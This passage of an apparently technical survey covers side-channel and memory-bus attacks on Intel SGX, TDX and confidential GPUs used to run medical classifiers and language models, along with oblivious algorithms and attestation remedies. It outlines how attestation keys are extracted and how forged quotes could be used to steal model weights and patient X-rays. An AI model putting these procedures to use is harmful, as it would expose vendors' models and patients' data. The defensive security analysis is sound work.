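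Kato and colleagues gave their attacker the positions directly instead of capturing them from a running enclave. When they limited the attacker to seeing which 64-byte cache lines were accessed, each holding 16 values, the attack's accuracy barely changed. A 4 KB page holds 1,024 values, so tracking pages alone would reveal much less.

If the labels were diagnoses, the server would learn which diseases appear in a hospital's training data, but not which patients have them. Clients could avoid the leak by choosing positions at random, but this usually makes the model worse.

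### Prompts and answers of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, and the model looks up each number in an embedding table, which has a row of values for every token. After the model generates its output tokens, another table turns their numbers back into text. All these steps involve lookups that depend on the text.

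*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on the embedding table in which a program without special privileges monitored the processor's cache while another program ran a language model on the same machine. The model feeds each new token back through the embedding table, so the lookups exposed the answer as well as the prompt. The attack can work even if a GPU does the rest of the computation, as long as the embedding lookup stays on the CPU. The traces had missing and false tokens, and the prompt's tokens appeared out of order because the model processes them in parallel.

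*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) targets the table that converts output tokens back into text. Several entries can share the same part of the cache, which makes the trace ambiguous, so the attacker uses another language model to turn it into plausible sentences.

Both experiments attacked local models running outside enclaves. A hostile kernel has more control than the spy programs used in those experiments. Embedding tables are also unusually easy to track by page. A row of 4,096 two-byte values takes up 8,192 bytes, or two whole pages, so the page numbers alone can identify the token. The attack on the output table would need some changes because it relies on memory shared by the spy and the victim to detect when decoding starts. A kernel could detect this with a page fault instead.

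*OTRO* (2026) considers a server that runs a language model in a trusted execution environment on a GPU and its tokenizer in another on a CPU. Encryption hides the traffic between them, but an attacker watching cache lines can still learn the structure of the prompt from the tokenizer's lookups in its vocabulary tables.

### Choosing a value without a branch

An oblivious algorithm avoids these leaks by making its memory accesses independent of the secret data. Any two inputs of the same length must produce access sequences that an observer cannot tell apart. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues built oblivious versions of five methods, including neural networks, decision trees and k-means clustering.

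The basic operation chooses between two values a and b without a branch:

r = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Here c is 1 to choose a and 0 to choose b. The program reads both values either way. In practice, developers often use the processor's conditional-move instruction, CMOV, which makes the same choice between values in registers, where an attacker cannot observe it. CMOV also works when the unchosen value is infinite, whereas the formula fails because zero times infinity is undefined.

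Suppose the first node of a decision tree, node 0, sends inputs above 0.6 to node 2 and all others to node 1. For an input of 0.7, c is 1 and the next node is

1·2 + 0·1 = 2.

The program has chosen node 2 without a branch, but reading only node 2 next would reveal the choice. It must therefore read every node on that level and keep the right one with the same formula. In a balanced tree with ten levels of tests, this means reading all 1,023 nodes, while an ordinary program would read ten. The oblivious version must also scan all the input's features at each level, because reading only the tested feature can identify the node.

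### Scanning an embedding table

The same method can hide a token. The program goes through the whole embedding table and updates its result at each row i:

r ← cᵢ·rowᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·r

Only the wanted row has cᵢ = 1. For a table with 128,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte values, each lookup reads

128,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 1,048,576,000 bytes,

or about 1.05 GB instead of 8 KB. This may be affordable for a large model. Generating one token with 8 billion two-byte weights already means reading about 16 GB, so the scan would add about 7%. The relative cost is much higher for a small model with a large vocabulary.

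Scanning the table separately for each token in a 1,000-token prompt would mean reading more than a terabyte. The program could instead scan the table once and compare each row with all 1,000 tokens, which reduces memory traffic but not the computation needed to select each token's row.

### Sorting and oblivious RAM

Scanning is too slow for federated learning with compressed updates. If n clients each send k entries for a model with d weights, a full scan for every entry takes about nkd steps. Kato and colleagues avoid this by sorting. Suppose a model has four weights, one hospital sends (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.1), and another sends (2, 0.3) and (3, 0.2). The enclave proceeds as follows:

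1. It adds a zero entry for every position: (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0).
2. It sorts all eight entries by position.
3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbouring entries with the same position. The last entry for each position keeps the total, and the others get a large dummy position.
4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end, and keeps the first four values: 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

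The enclave uses bitonic sort, which compares pairs of entries in an order that depends only on the length of the list. It swaps and adds entries with branch-free code, so an observer cannot tell how many entries share a position. The number of steps grows roughly as (nk + d)·log²(nk + d).

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a more general solution that hides which item a program reads by moving items around. The square-root version, which *OTRO* uses for its tokenizer tables, stores N items and √N dummies in a secret random order and keeps recently used items in a small stash. For each lookup, the program scans the stash, then fetches the item from its slot if it wasn't in the stash, or an unused dummy if it was. Either way, an observer sees the program read a new random slot. After √N lookups, the program reshuffles everything.

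For the embedding table above, √N is about 358, so a lookup reads at most 359 rows, or 2.9 MB. But reshuffling the table with a bitonic sort takes about 10 million swaps, or 28,000 per lookup. Together, the lookups and reshuffling move nearly as much data as the full scans. ORAM is more attractive if the program can reshuffle during idle periods or if the items are small, as they are in a tokenizer's tables.

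Path ORAM, another common design, needs far fewer steps in theory, but it assumes a small private memory that the attacker cannot observe. In SGX, only the processor's registers qualify, so the program has to access everything else obliviously, which adds a large overhead. Kato and colleagues found that their sorting method was more than ten times faster than a version of Path ORAM adapted to SGX.

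### What obliviousness costs

Grover and colleagues wrote a tool that finds input-dependent branches in Torch and replaces them with conditional moves. Fifteen of Torch's 18 activation functions had such branches, as did maximum pooling and the final step that picks the most likely class. All of these branches either assigned a value or did nothing, so the tool could replace them automatically. To check the result, they recorded every instruction and memory address while their models classified the test images, and found that the recordings did not differ between inputs. The tool might miss some branches in other code, such as hand-written assembly.

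Running 11 image classifiers this way in client SGX took 17.18% longer on average than running them without SGX. SGX itself caused nearly all of the slowdown, mostly through paging, and obliviousness added only about 1%. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), a survey, attributes the full 17.18% to preventing side channels, which greatly overstates the overhead of doing so. For the neural network that Ohrimenko and colleagues tested, the survey reports an overhead of 0.02%, while Grover and colleagues report about 0.3%, but either would be negligible.

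Protection slows operations more when they depend more on secret data. OLIVE took a few seconds to combine updates for a model with a million weights when 100 clients each sent 1% of their entries. In a test with 10,000 clients, the list of entries outgrew the processor's 96 MB of enclave memory, and sorting it took 290 seconds. Processing the clients in groups of about 100 cut this to around 10 seconds. The vendor's dense classifier could therefore be made oblivious with little slowdown, but a decision tree or a scheme for compressed updates might need a redesign.

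### When encrypted memory repeats itself

An attacker who can read the encrypted memory can still learn about a program's data when its memory addresses are fixed. With encryption like that of Scalable SGX, the attacker can infer from an unchanged ciphertext that the program has written the same value again. Neural networks do this often. If ReLU writes a zero to memory that already holds zero, the ciphertext stays the same and the attacker learns that the neuron was inactive, even if the code has no branch.

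Yuan and colleagues used these repetitions in *CIPHERSTEAL* to reconstruct images. Their attacker first sends the victim model other images and learns how the repetitions relate to them. In one test, the victim model diagnosed 14 diseases from chest X-rays, and the attacker had images of only seven. The same classifier gave the reconstructed X-rays the same diagnosis as the originals 90.1% of the time when Glow had compiled the model, and 77.1% when it ran in PyTorch. When the attacker had only healthy X-rays to learn from, the rates were 78.1% and 68.8%. The reconstructions also showed the lungs and ribs in the same positions as the originals.

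Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) stole models in a similar way in *HyperTheft*. They trained a network that turns a record of repetitions into weights for a new model that does the same job. Recovering millions of weights exactly was unrealistic, because the repetitions carry only part of the information and a few wrong weights can ruin a model. The network learned from the attacker's own models and tasks, so the attacker never had to query the victim. For a task with two classes, a record of one run was enough. The stolen chest X-ray classifiers were right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with 90% to 95% for the originals.

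Both studies concern AMD SEV, a technology for confidential virtual machines. Its versions at the time let the host's software read encrypted memory. The researchers recorded the large transformer models with a tool for that hardware. They simulated the records for most of the other models, including those behind the X-ray results above, because a more precise tool did not work with AMD's latest firmware.

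SGX does not let software read an enclave's ciphertext, so the hostile operating system in the hospital example could not carry out these attacks. Intel TDX, which runs confidential virtual machines, returns zeros when outside software tries to read their encrypted memory. An attacker who taps the memory hardware could still see the repetitions in the ciphertext on Scalable SGX, but not on client SGX.

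An attacker who can see which ciphertexts change in memory could also undermine some oblivious algorithms. A program that hides a write by rewriting many other values unchanged makes the same accesses every time, but only the value that changed gets a new ciphertext. Yuan and colleagues suggest in *HyperTheft* adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before writing them to memory. Networks tolerate small errors, so this might reduce accuracy only slightly, but they did not test it.

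### What oblivious code still shows

An oblivious algorithm hides the differences between inputs of the same length, but not the length. An attacker who controls the kernel can still see how many X-rays a hospital sends and when, and how many tokens a language model processes. A program can hide the exact length of its inputs by padding them to a few standard sizes. If it rounds every prompt up to the next power of two, a 600-token prompt becomes 1,024 tokens, which adds 424 extra tokens to process.

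The architecture also remains visible, because the number and size of the layers determine the accesses. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes how to extract a neural network's architecture from an SGX enclave by interrupting the enclave after each instruction. Grover and colleagues treat the architecture as public, which suits a vendor who uses a standard classifier but not one whose advantage is the design itself. They also leave it to other defences to hide timing differences, which can remain even when instructions access the same addresses.

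### Learning from permitted answers

A customer can attack a model without observing the enclave. They can train a copy on the model's answers (model extraction), or check whether the model is unusually confident about a record, which suggests that the record was in the training data (membership inference). The enclave works as intended in both cases. The hospital itself might be the attacker, and remote attestation would only assure it that the answers came from the right model.

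The vendor can make copying harder by returning only the diagnosis, without confidence scores. In HyperTheft's experiments with such answers, an attacker starting from scratch needed at least 80 queries for every 100 images in the victim model's training set to match that model's accuracy. An attacker starting from weights stolen through repeated ciphertexts needed about 15. If the vendor trained on 100,000 X-rays and allows each customer 1,000 queries, the first attacker would need at least 80 accounts and the second about 15. Both would also need suitable X-rays of every disease, which may be harder to get than the accounts.

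Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) report in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have used mathematical methods to copy networks with high fidelity even when the networks return only labels. These methods have usually been limited to networks with two or three layers.

An enclave can enforce a query limit with a counter that the host can't reset, but this does little against membership inference, because an attacker may need only one query to test whether a patient's data was used in training. Withholding confidence scores helps more, though a wrong diagnosis of an X-ray is still weak evidence that the model never trained on it. Access to weights makes the attack easier. On chest X-rays, attackers using models stolen with HyperTheft guessed membership correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 72% for attackers who had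 the victim's own weights and 50% for random guessing.

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one patient therefore barely changes the probability of any result if ε and δ are small. If δ is zero and the attacker initially thinks membership is as likely as not, the chance of guessing correctly is at most

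e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. Attackers with full access to the weights achieved slightly less than 73% on chest X-rays, so a guarantee with ε = 1 might not improve on the protection the model already provides in practice. Vendors usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on the training and adding random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes the classifier less accurate. The guarantee covers individual records, so it does not stop a customer from copying the model's behavior.

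An enclave can reduce the noise needed in federated learning. If hospitals do not trust the server, each has to add enough noise to protect its own update. If 100 hospitals add independent noise of the same size, the noise in the total is √100 = 10 times as large as one hospital's. Kato and colleagues point out that an enclave can replace the trusted server, add noise once to the total, and release only the result. The enclave still has to compute the sum obliviously, because noise added at the end does not hide the earlier memory accesses.

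## Attack experiments with access to the memory hardware

The operating system in the hospital example cannot read an enclave's encrypted memory, but someone who opens the server can record the encrypted data as it travels to the memory modules. The usual tool is an interposer between a module and its socket. In 2020, before Scalable SGX went on sale, Lee, Jung and colleagues used this kind of access to track which addresses an enclave read, as described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. SGX does not encrypt addresses, but an attacker sees only requests for data that is not already in the processor's caches.

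That work alarmed few people, partly because the equipment was expensive. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of about $170,000 for such equipment in a poster on their attack *TEE.fail*. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000. Four attacks published since autumn 2025 were all cheap, and they obtained far more than addresses. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory, with DDR4 used in third-generation Xeon servers and DDR5 in later ones.

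| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | About $1,000 | Third-generation Xeon | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | Third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Power to read and write SGX enclave memory |
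| TEE.fail, autumn 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Fifth-generation Xeon; AMD Zen 5 | The key that certifies SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Intel TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected TDX memory and a forged TDX measurement |

### A dictionary of ciphertexts

On Scalable SGX, the same 16-byte value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the machine restarts. An observer can use these repeats to recover a secret.

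Suppose an enclave signs messages with a secret key whose bits are 11 01 10 01. Many signing routines work through the key a few bits at a time. This one handles two bits per step, so it first calculates a table of four values, T0 to T3, and then copies the value that matches each pair of bits to one working location in memory. Someone tapping that location would see the following, with each ciphertext shortened to two characters:

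| Step | Key bits | Value copied | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | T3 | 9c |
| 2 | 01 | T1 | 41 |
| 3 | 10 | T2 | e7 |
| 4 | 01 | T1 | 41 |

The repeated 41 shows that the second and fourth pairs of bits are equal. To learn what the bits are, the attacker needs a dictionary that gives the ciphertext of each table value at that address. The table does not depend on the secret key, so the attacker can calculate T0 to T3 and only has to get them encrypted at that address. On Scalable SGX, the attacker could do this with their own enclave, because all enclaves share one memory key and the kernel chooses which physical pages each one gets. Once the dictionary maps T1 to 41, T2 to e7 and T3 to 9c, the attacker can read off the whole key.

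Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the values it writes still differ from key to key.

The method works only on data with few possible values. A block of eight 16-bit weights has 2^128 possible contents, too many to list. In an X-ray, a dictionary could pick out blocks of plain black background but little of the detail around the lungs. The WireTap researchers acknowledge that they "cannot decrypt arbitrary memory", in remarks quoted in the forum discussion *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*. Yuan and colleagues reconstructed X-rays from repeated ciphertexts, but they needed a trained model and similar images. An attacker who wants exact weights would do better to steal a cryptographic key.

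### Recording a signature

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, targeted the attestation key. SecurityWeek reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics, slowed the DDR4 traffic so they could record it, and flushed the processor's caches to force the enclave's data out to memory.

TEE.fail extended this to DDR5, which was harder. SGX and TDX need at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, and the researchers could record only one channel. Chuang and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

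1. They worked out which physical addresses lead to which module and channel.
2. They changed the kernel so that it placed the pages of interest on the channel they were recording.
3. They flushed the caches, so that the enclave's reads and writes reached the memory module.
4. They tracked and paused the enclave through its page accesses, to start recording at the right moment.
5. They matched the recorded ciphertexts against a dictionary.

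The attacker therefore needs control of both the kernel and the hardware, as Schneier (2025) also points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes.

The researchers used the method on the Intel enclave that certifies each server's quoting enclave. SGX and TDX both depend on this certifying enclave. The researchers extracted its private key by recording a single signing operation on a server that Intel's attestation data listed as fully up to date.

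The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines share one master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key directly from one machine's Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the master key, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have been enough to stop them. The vendor's classifier has a similar weakness because it uses a private key to decrypt the vendor's message containing the key to the weights. An attacker who extracted that private key could decrypt the message too.

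### Quotes for an enclave that does not exist

With a stolen certification key, attackers can approve an attestation key of their own and sign any report they like, on any computer. In the hospital example, the theft could proceed like this:

1. The attacker copies the encrypted weights from the rented server's disk and starts an ordinary program, outside any enclave, that generates a key pair.
2. The vendor sends a nonce. The program writes a quote containing the real classifier's MRENCLAVE, a debug flag set to off, and a hash of the nonce and its own public key.
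3. The vendor checks the quote, finds nothing wrong and sends the key to the weights.
4. The attacker decrypts the weights and runs the real classifier in ordinary memory.
5. The hospital receives an equally convincing quote and sends its X-rays. The attacker keeps copies and returns correct diagnoses.

Neither customer would see anything unusual. A fresh nonce does not help, because the attacker can sign a new quote for it. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but the forged quotes contain no sign of the theft.

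As in a diversion attack, an attacker can extract the key from a machine other than the rented server. An intruder who controls only the rented server's operating system could then use that key to answer the vendor, unless the customers check which machine signed the quote.

Chuang and colleagues tested forged quotes on real software. With dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, they passed attestation for NVIDIA's protected GPUs by presenting evidence from a GPU in another computer, while their own workload ran unprotected.

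### Redirecting memory

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes where data goes, whereas a passive interposer can only observe it. It followed *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an attack by some of the same researchers that cost about $10. BadRAM made two addresses point to the same memory location and broke the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines. Scalable SGX already tested for such duplicates at start-up, and AMD added a test in response.

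Battering RAM passes the startup test because its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts. The interposer then begins redirecting addresses "with just a flip of a switch", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven put the cost of the module at under 50 euros and said the software fixes for BadRAM leave the hardware exposed.

Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Redirection is so powerful partly because enclaves share a memory key. An attacker could save the ciphertext of a page of weights, wait until the kernel has given that physical page to the attacker's own enclave, and put the ciphertext back. The processor would then decrypt the weights for that enclave. The attacker needs no dictionary, so the number of possible values no longer protects the model. An attacker could also use write access to replace part of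 the classifier after the vendor had checked its measurement.

### Dropping writes

DDR5 changed the format of memory commands in a way that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found that they could make writes disappear instead:

1. When the processor sends a write, the interposer introduces a parity error, which makes the command look like a faulty transmission.
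2. The memory module discards the command and tries to raise an alert.
3. The interposer blocks the alert.
4. The processor carries on as if the write had succeeded. When it next reads that address, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

The interposer's parts cost $159 per system if someone builds ten, not counting labour or research. An attacker can install it in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed. The recording equipment had to slow the memory, which an operator might notice. The researchers published the board designs and firmware.

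The attack exploits the lack of freshness checks in server memory encryption, which would detect old data being replayed. Fortanix, a confidential-computing company, had already described to Intel in 2025 a possible attack using an interposer that can replay data.

De Meulemeester and colleagues' experiments on Intel hardware concern TDX, which keeps each virtual machine's page tables encrypted and lets only Intel's firmware change them. When the firmware adds a table, it first fills it with empty entries. The interposer drops those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's virtual machine can then map its memory to any physical address.

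The attackers first switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. The setting is encrypted under a different key, so whatever they wrote there decrypted to random bits. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so it took two attempts on average. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext, and the attackers restored the original data afterwards. The attack worked only in TDX's default mode, which does not store cryptographic tags with the data.

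The researchers also got a virtual machine that they controlled, and that contained a backdoor, to pass attestation by replacing its measurement with that of a legitimate one. The optional tags did not stop this, because the attacker's virtual machine and its measurement use the same key.

There is less evidence on Scalable SGX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop works against it, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list it among the designs without freshness. But both sources describe Intel results in detail only for TDX, and the route through encrypted page tables is specific to TDX because SGX leaves page tables to the kernel.

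A simpler use of dropped writes should carry over to SGX. Suppose the vendor's enclave has counted 10 queries from a customer and writes 11 to memory. If the interposer drops that write and the value is no longer in the processor's caches, the enclave will read 10 again. Using the same weakness to read the classifier's weights would take further steps, and the TDX experiments do not show that those steps work on SGX.

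### What client SGX would have detected

Intel designed client SGX to resist this kind of attacker. Its version numbers change the ciphertext at every write, which makes a dictionary useless. Its tree of counters would expose a dropped write to the query count, even if the interposer dropped the new version number too.

Chuang and colleagues call the server design "a step back", made to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. But the client design's integrity tree protects only data that leaves the processor, so it doesn't help if an attacker extracts secrets from the chip itself.

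On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor, a chip sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names. This key decrypts each device's SGX key. He did not use an interposer. Intel (2026) responded in April that the researcher had physical access to machines without current patches or the recommended write protection, and had used flaws dating as far back as 2017 to put the chip into an unlocked state.

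Intel says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. It advised manufacturers to finish locking down their machines before sale and planned to update its attestation data for the affected chips. A hospital renting a Xeon server would not be using one of these chips. But an attacker might present a quote from one, so a verifier should not accept every processor that Intel has certified.

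### Is a technician part of the threat?

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the interposer attacks. Intel argues that its 2021 paper on Scalable SGX already described the limits of the encryption. It therefore declined to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

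There is a reasonable case for this, because cloud companies guard their buildings and the published attacks require both control of the server's software and physical access to the machine. A system can also be worth using even if it doesn't stop every attacker. One participant in the forum discussion argued that WireTap did not change the general assessment of SGX, since nobody should have relied on a single machine's security or left physical access open.

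Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, writes that the threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks". That is too strong for SGX, since Intel's 2015 tutorial promised some protection against hardware attackers. Intel has been consistent about Scalable SGX, but customers who learned about SGX from the earlier documents had reason to expect more protection.

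The researchers' main objection concerns who can get physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff and contractors, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments that compel a company to let them in. Installing the interposer takes only one brief visit, after which the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack in software. Chuang and colleagues add that many applications use these systems to avoid trusting the operator, yet the vendors' threat model relies on the operator for physical security. The conflict is worst in blockchain networks that anyone can join, where the operator may keep the server at home.

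The hospital is somewhere in between, because it wanted protection from both outside intruders and the cloud company, which owns the building that houses the hardware.

| Attacker | Can tap or alter the rented server's memory | Can use a key stolen from another server |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who controls only the operating system | No | Yes, if customers accept any certified machine |
| Technician who does not control the software | Not with these attacks | Only if they can also redirect the customers' traffic |
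| Technician who also controls the operating system | Yes | Yes, on the same condition as the intruder |

Scalable SGX can still protect the X-rays from the intruder in the first row if the hospital trusts the cloud company to guard its machines and checks which machine it is connected to. If the hospital distrusts the company itself, the published experiments give it little reason to rely on Scalable SGX alone.

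### Remedies and what they cost

A complete fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains that authentication codes alone do not stop replay. New processors would therefore need something like the integrity tree in client SGX.

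The tree would slow a large model by adding memory traffic, which is why Johnson and colleagues removed it. In the client design, version numbers and tags each took up roughly an eighth as much space as the data. A language model that reads 16 GB of weights for each token would therefore read about 4 GB more, not counting the upper levels of the tree. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Intel's plan to drop SGX after Diamond Rapids makes a fix for SGX even less likely.

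The BadRAM researchers suggest putting memory inside the processor package, where an interposer cannot reach it. They note that this limits how much memory a machine can have and makes the memory hard to change later.

Intel recommends an optional mode that stores a tag with each line of memory. Because the tag depends on the address, the mode helps against redirected addresses, but not against dictionaries or dropped writes. Third-generation Xeons, which Battering RAM attacked, do not have this mode.

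Software could hide repeated values by adding fresh random bits to each block before writing it to memory. If half of every 16-byte block were random, the protected data would take up twice the memory. This might be practical for a signing key but hardly for all of a model's intermediate results, and it would not stop an attacker who redirects addresses.

The most practical remedy for now is to check where the machine is. Each processor has a permanent identifier, included in the Intel certificate that comes with its quotes. The cloud company can publish a signed list of its servers' identifiers, and the hospital can reject quotes from any other machine. A key stolen from a server in the attacker's home is then useless, because Intel's certificate ties it to an identifier that is not on the list.

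Several schemes do this:

| Scheme | Where it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | SGX and TDX | Intel only |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key issued for a particular cloud company | SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud companies registered with AMD |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Machines with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component | Takes 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM quote, and the TPM may have flaws of its own |
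| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent | Every organisation has to issue and distribute its own certificates |

In tests on a Microsoft Azure server, TEE Anchor added about 5.5 milliseconds to the check of an SGX quote, or 4.5% of the total time. It also lets an organisation withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel.

The larger drawback of these schemes is that users must trust the company's technicians. The schemes establish only which company manages a server, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Hardware could also be attacked in transit. A participant in the forum discussion imagined a delivery company extracting a key from every processor on its way to a large cloud provider. Those processors would later appear on the provider's list, and the stolen keys would match them. *TEE Anchor*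 suggests that organisations reset such platform secrets when they install a machine, using a function called SGX Factory Reset. This would address keys copied during delivery, but not an interposer left in the server.

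## Measurements of confidential virtual machines and GPUs for large models

Because Intel plans to drop SGX after Diamond Rapids, its later servers will rely on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to protect software from a hostile host. TDX, which first appeared in fourth-generation Xeon servers, isolates whole virtual machines. It suits large language models better than SGX because these models usually need GPUs, which an SGX enclave cannot protect.

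Suppose the vendor adds a language model that drafts a report on each X-ray. The vendor has to choose between an enclave, a TDX virtual machine that uses only the CPU, and a virtual machine with a protected GPU. These options differ in speed, price, and how much software the hospital has to trust.

### A boundary around the whole virtual machine

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, called the guest. Normally, the hypervisor writes the page tables that map the guest's memory to the server's physical memory, so it can read anything the guest stores. With TDX, the hypervisor still controls when the guest runs and which physical pages it gets, but it can change the mapping of the guest's private memory only through the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that the module runs in its own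 processor mode and in an isolated range of memory.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of page tables for each virtual machine, one for private memory and one for memory that the guest deliberately shares with the host, for example to send network traffic. The guest must accept each new private page before using it. Each virtual machine also has its own memory encryption key, whereas all SGX enclaves on a physical machine share one.

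SGX leaves the page tables to the kernel and checks them in microcode, which Intel keeps secret. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, so outside researchers can study more of the design. They still have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the published code. Like SGX, TDX does not guarantee availability, and its threat model excludes side channels such as timing.

| | SGX enclave | TDX virtual machine |
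|---|---|---|
| Code inside the boundary | The program and its libraries, often with a library operating system | Firmware, a full operating system, its services and the program |
| Work to move a model in | Write a configuration file and work around unsupported system calls | Usually none for the program; the guest's operating system must support TDX |
| What attestation identifies | The code and data loaded into one enclave | The guest's firmware, kernel and start-up settings, and any programs the guest chooses to record |
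| Devices | All outside | Outside by default, but the guest can use a GPU that has its own protection |

The Intel employee AnandP describes the same trade-off in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*. He or she writes that SGX has the smallest trust boundary of any data-centre technology, while customers like TDX because they often don't need to change their code. Chrapek and colleagues set up language models in both and found TDX considerably easier. But Gramine encrypts an enclave's files automatically, while the owner of a TDX virtual machine has to set up disk encryption separately.

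### Replacing the SGX quoting enclave

TDX attestation has depended on SGX. The TDX module writes a report on the virtual machine, and an SGX quoting enclave on the host checks the report and signs the quote. According to slides from Intel (2024), SGX and TDX share one set of Intel certificates, and the server's owner has to enable SGX for TDX to work. This is why the TEE.fail researchers could forge quotes for both after stealing one key.

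Intel therefore needs another way to sign TDX quotes on servers without SGX. In February 2026, Intel released a draft specification for public review, "Intel TDX Module Extension for Quoting", which may still change. The module's interface definitions also include fields for the available attestation keys and for the size of a quote received from the module, so Intel apparently intends the module to supply quotes itself.

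This would remove the dependence on SGX but might not protect the signing key from an interposer. The processor encrypts the module's memory the same way it encrypts the virtual machines' memory, so the key could remain exposed unless Intel also changes the encryption or keeps the key out of main memory.

### How a GPU joins the protected environment

Slalom had to disguise the data it sent to a GPU because the host could read everything there. NVIDIA's H100 and later server GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the host's access, so the GPU can work on the real data. A virtual machine uses it as follows:

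1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and generates an attestation key, which it certifies with an identity key built into the chip.
2. The virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier checks the certificates and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret key for the data they exchange.
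5. The driver encrypts each block of data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can access. The GPU copies the block and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

The host carries only encrypted data over PCI Express, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Existing GPU programs need no changes. The hospital now has to trust NVIDIA's hardware and firmware as well as Intel's, and check evidence from both.

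Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A model that needs several H100s must therefore send data between them through the host processor. They report that the next generation, Blackwell, adds both kinds of encryption.

The bounce buffer is also slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied data to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, loading a model with 16 GB of weights takes about 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay hardly matters if the weights stay on the GPU, but it would badly slow a model whose weights are repeatedly swapped in and out.

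TDX Connect, an extension of TDX, is meant to remove this detour. Once a virtual machine has verified a device, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Intel's Xeon 6 processors support this, but the GPU and the hypervisor must support it too. AnandP expected the other parts to be ready later in 2025, and said that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell. But *EnclaveX* reported that NVIDIA did not yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that hardware and driver support was not yet available for their Blackwell system. Intel published a draft interface for a simplified version of TDX Connect in September 2026.

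### Llama 2 in SGX, in TDX and on an H100

Chrapek and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Intel provided hardware and some of the funding. They ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on servers with two fifth-generation Xeon processors. For the GPU tests, they ran the 7-billion-weight model on an H100 with 94 GB of memory, rented from Microsoft Azure. The GPU's host had an AMD processor, so these tests measured NVIDIA's confidential mode with AMD's virtual machines, not with TDX.

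| Setup | Overhead |
|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 4.80% to 6.15% |
| Ordinary virtual machine, one processor | 1.82% to 5.38% |
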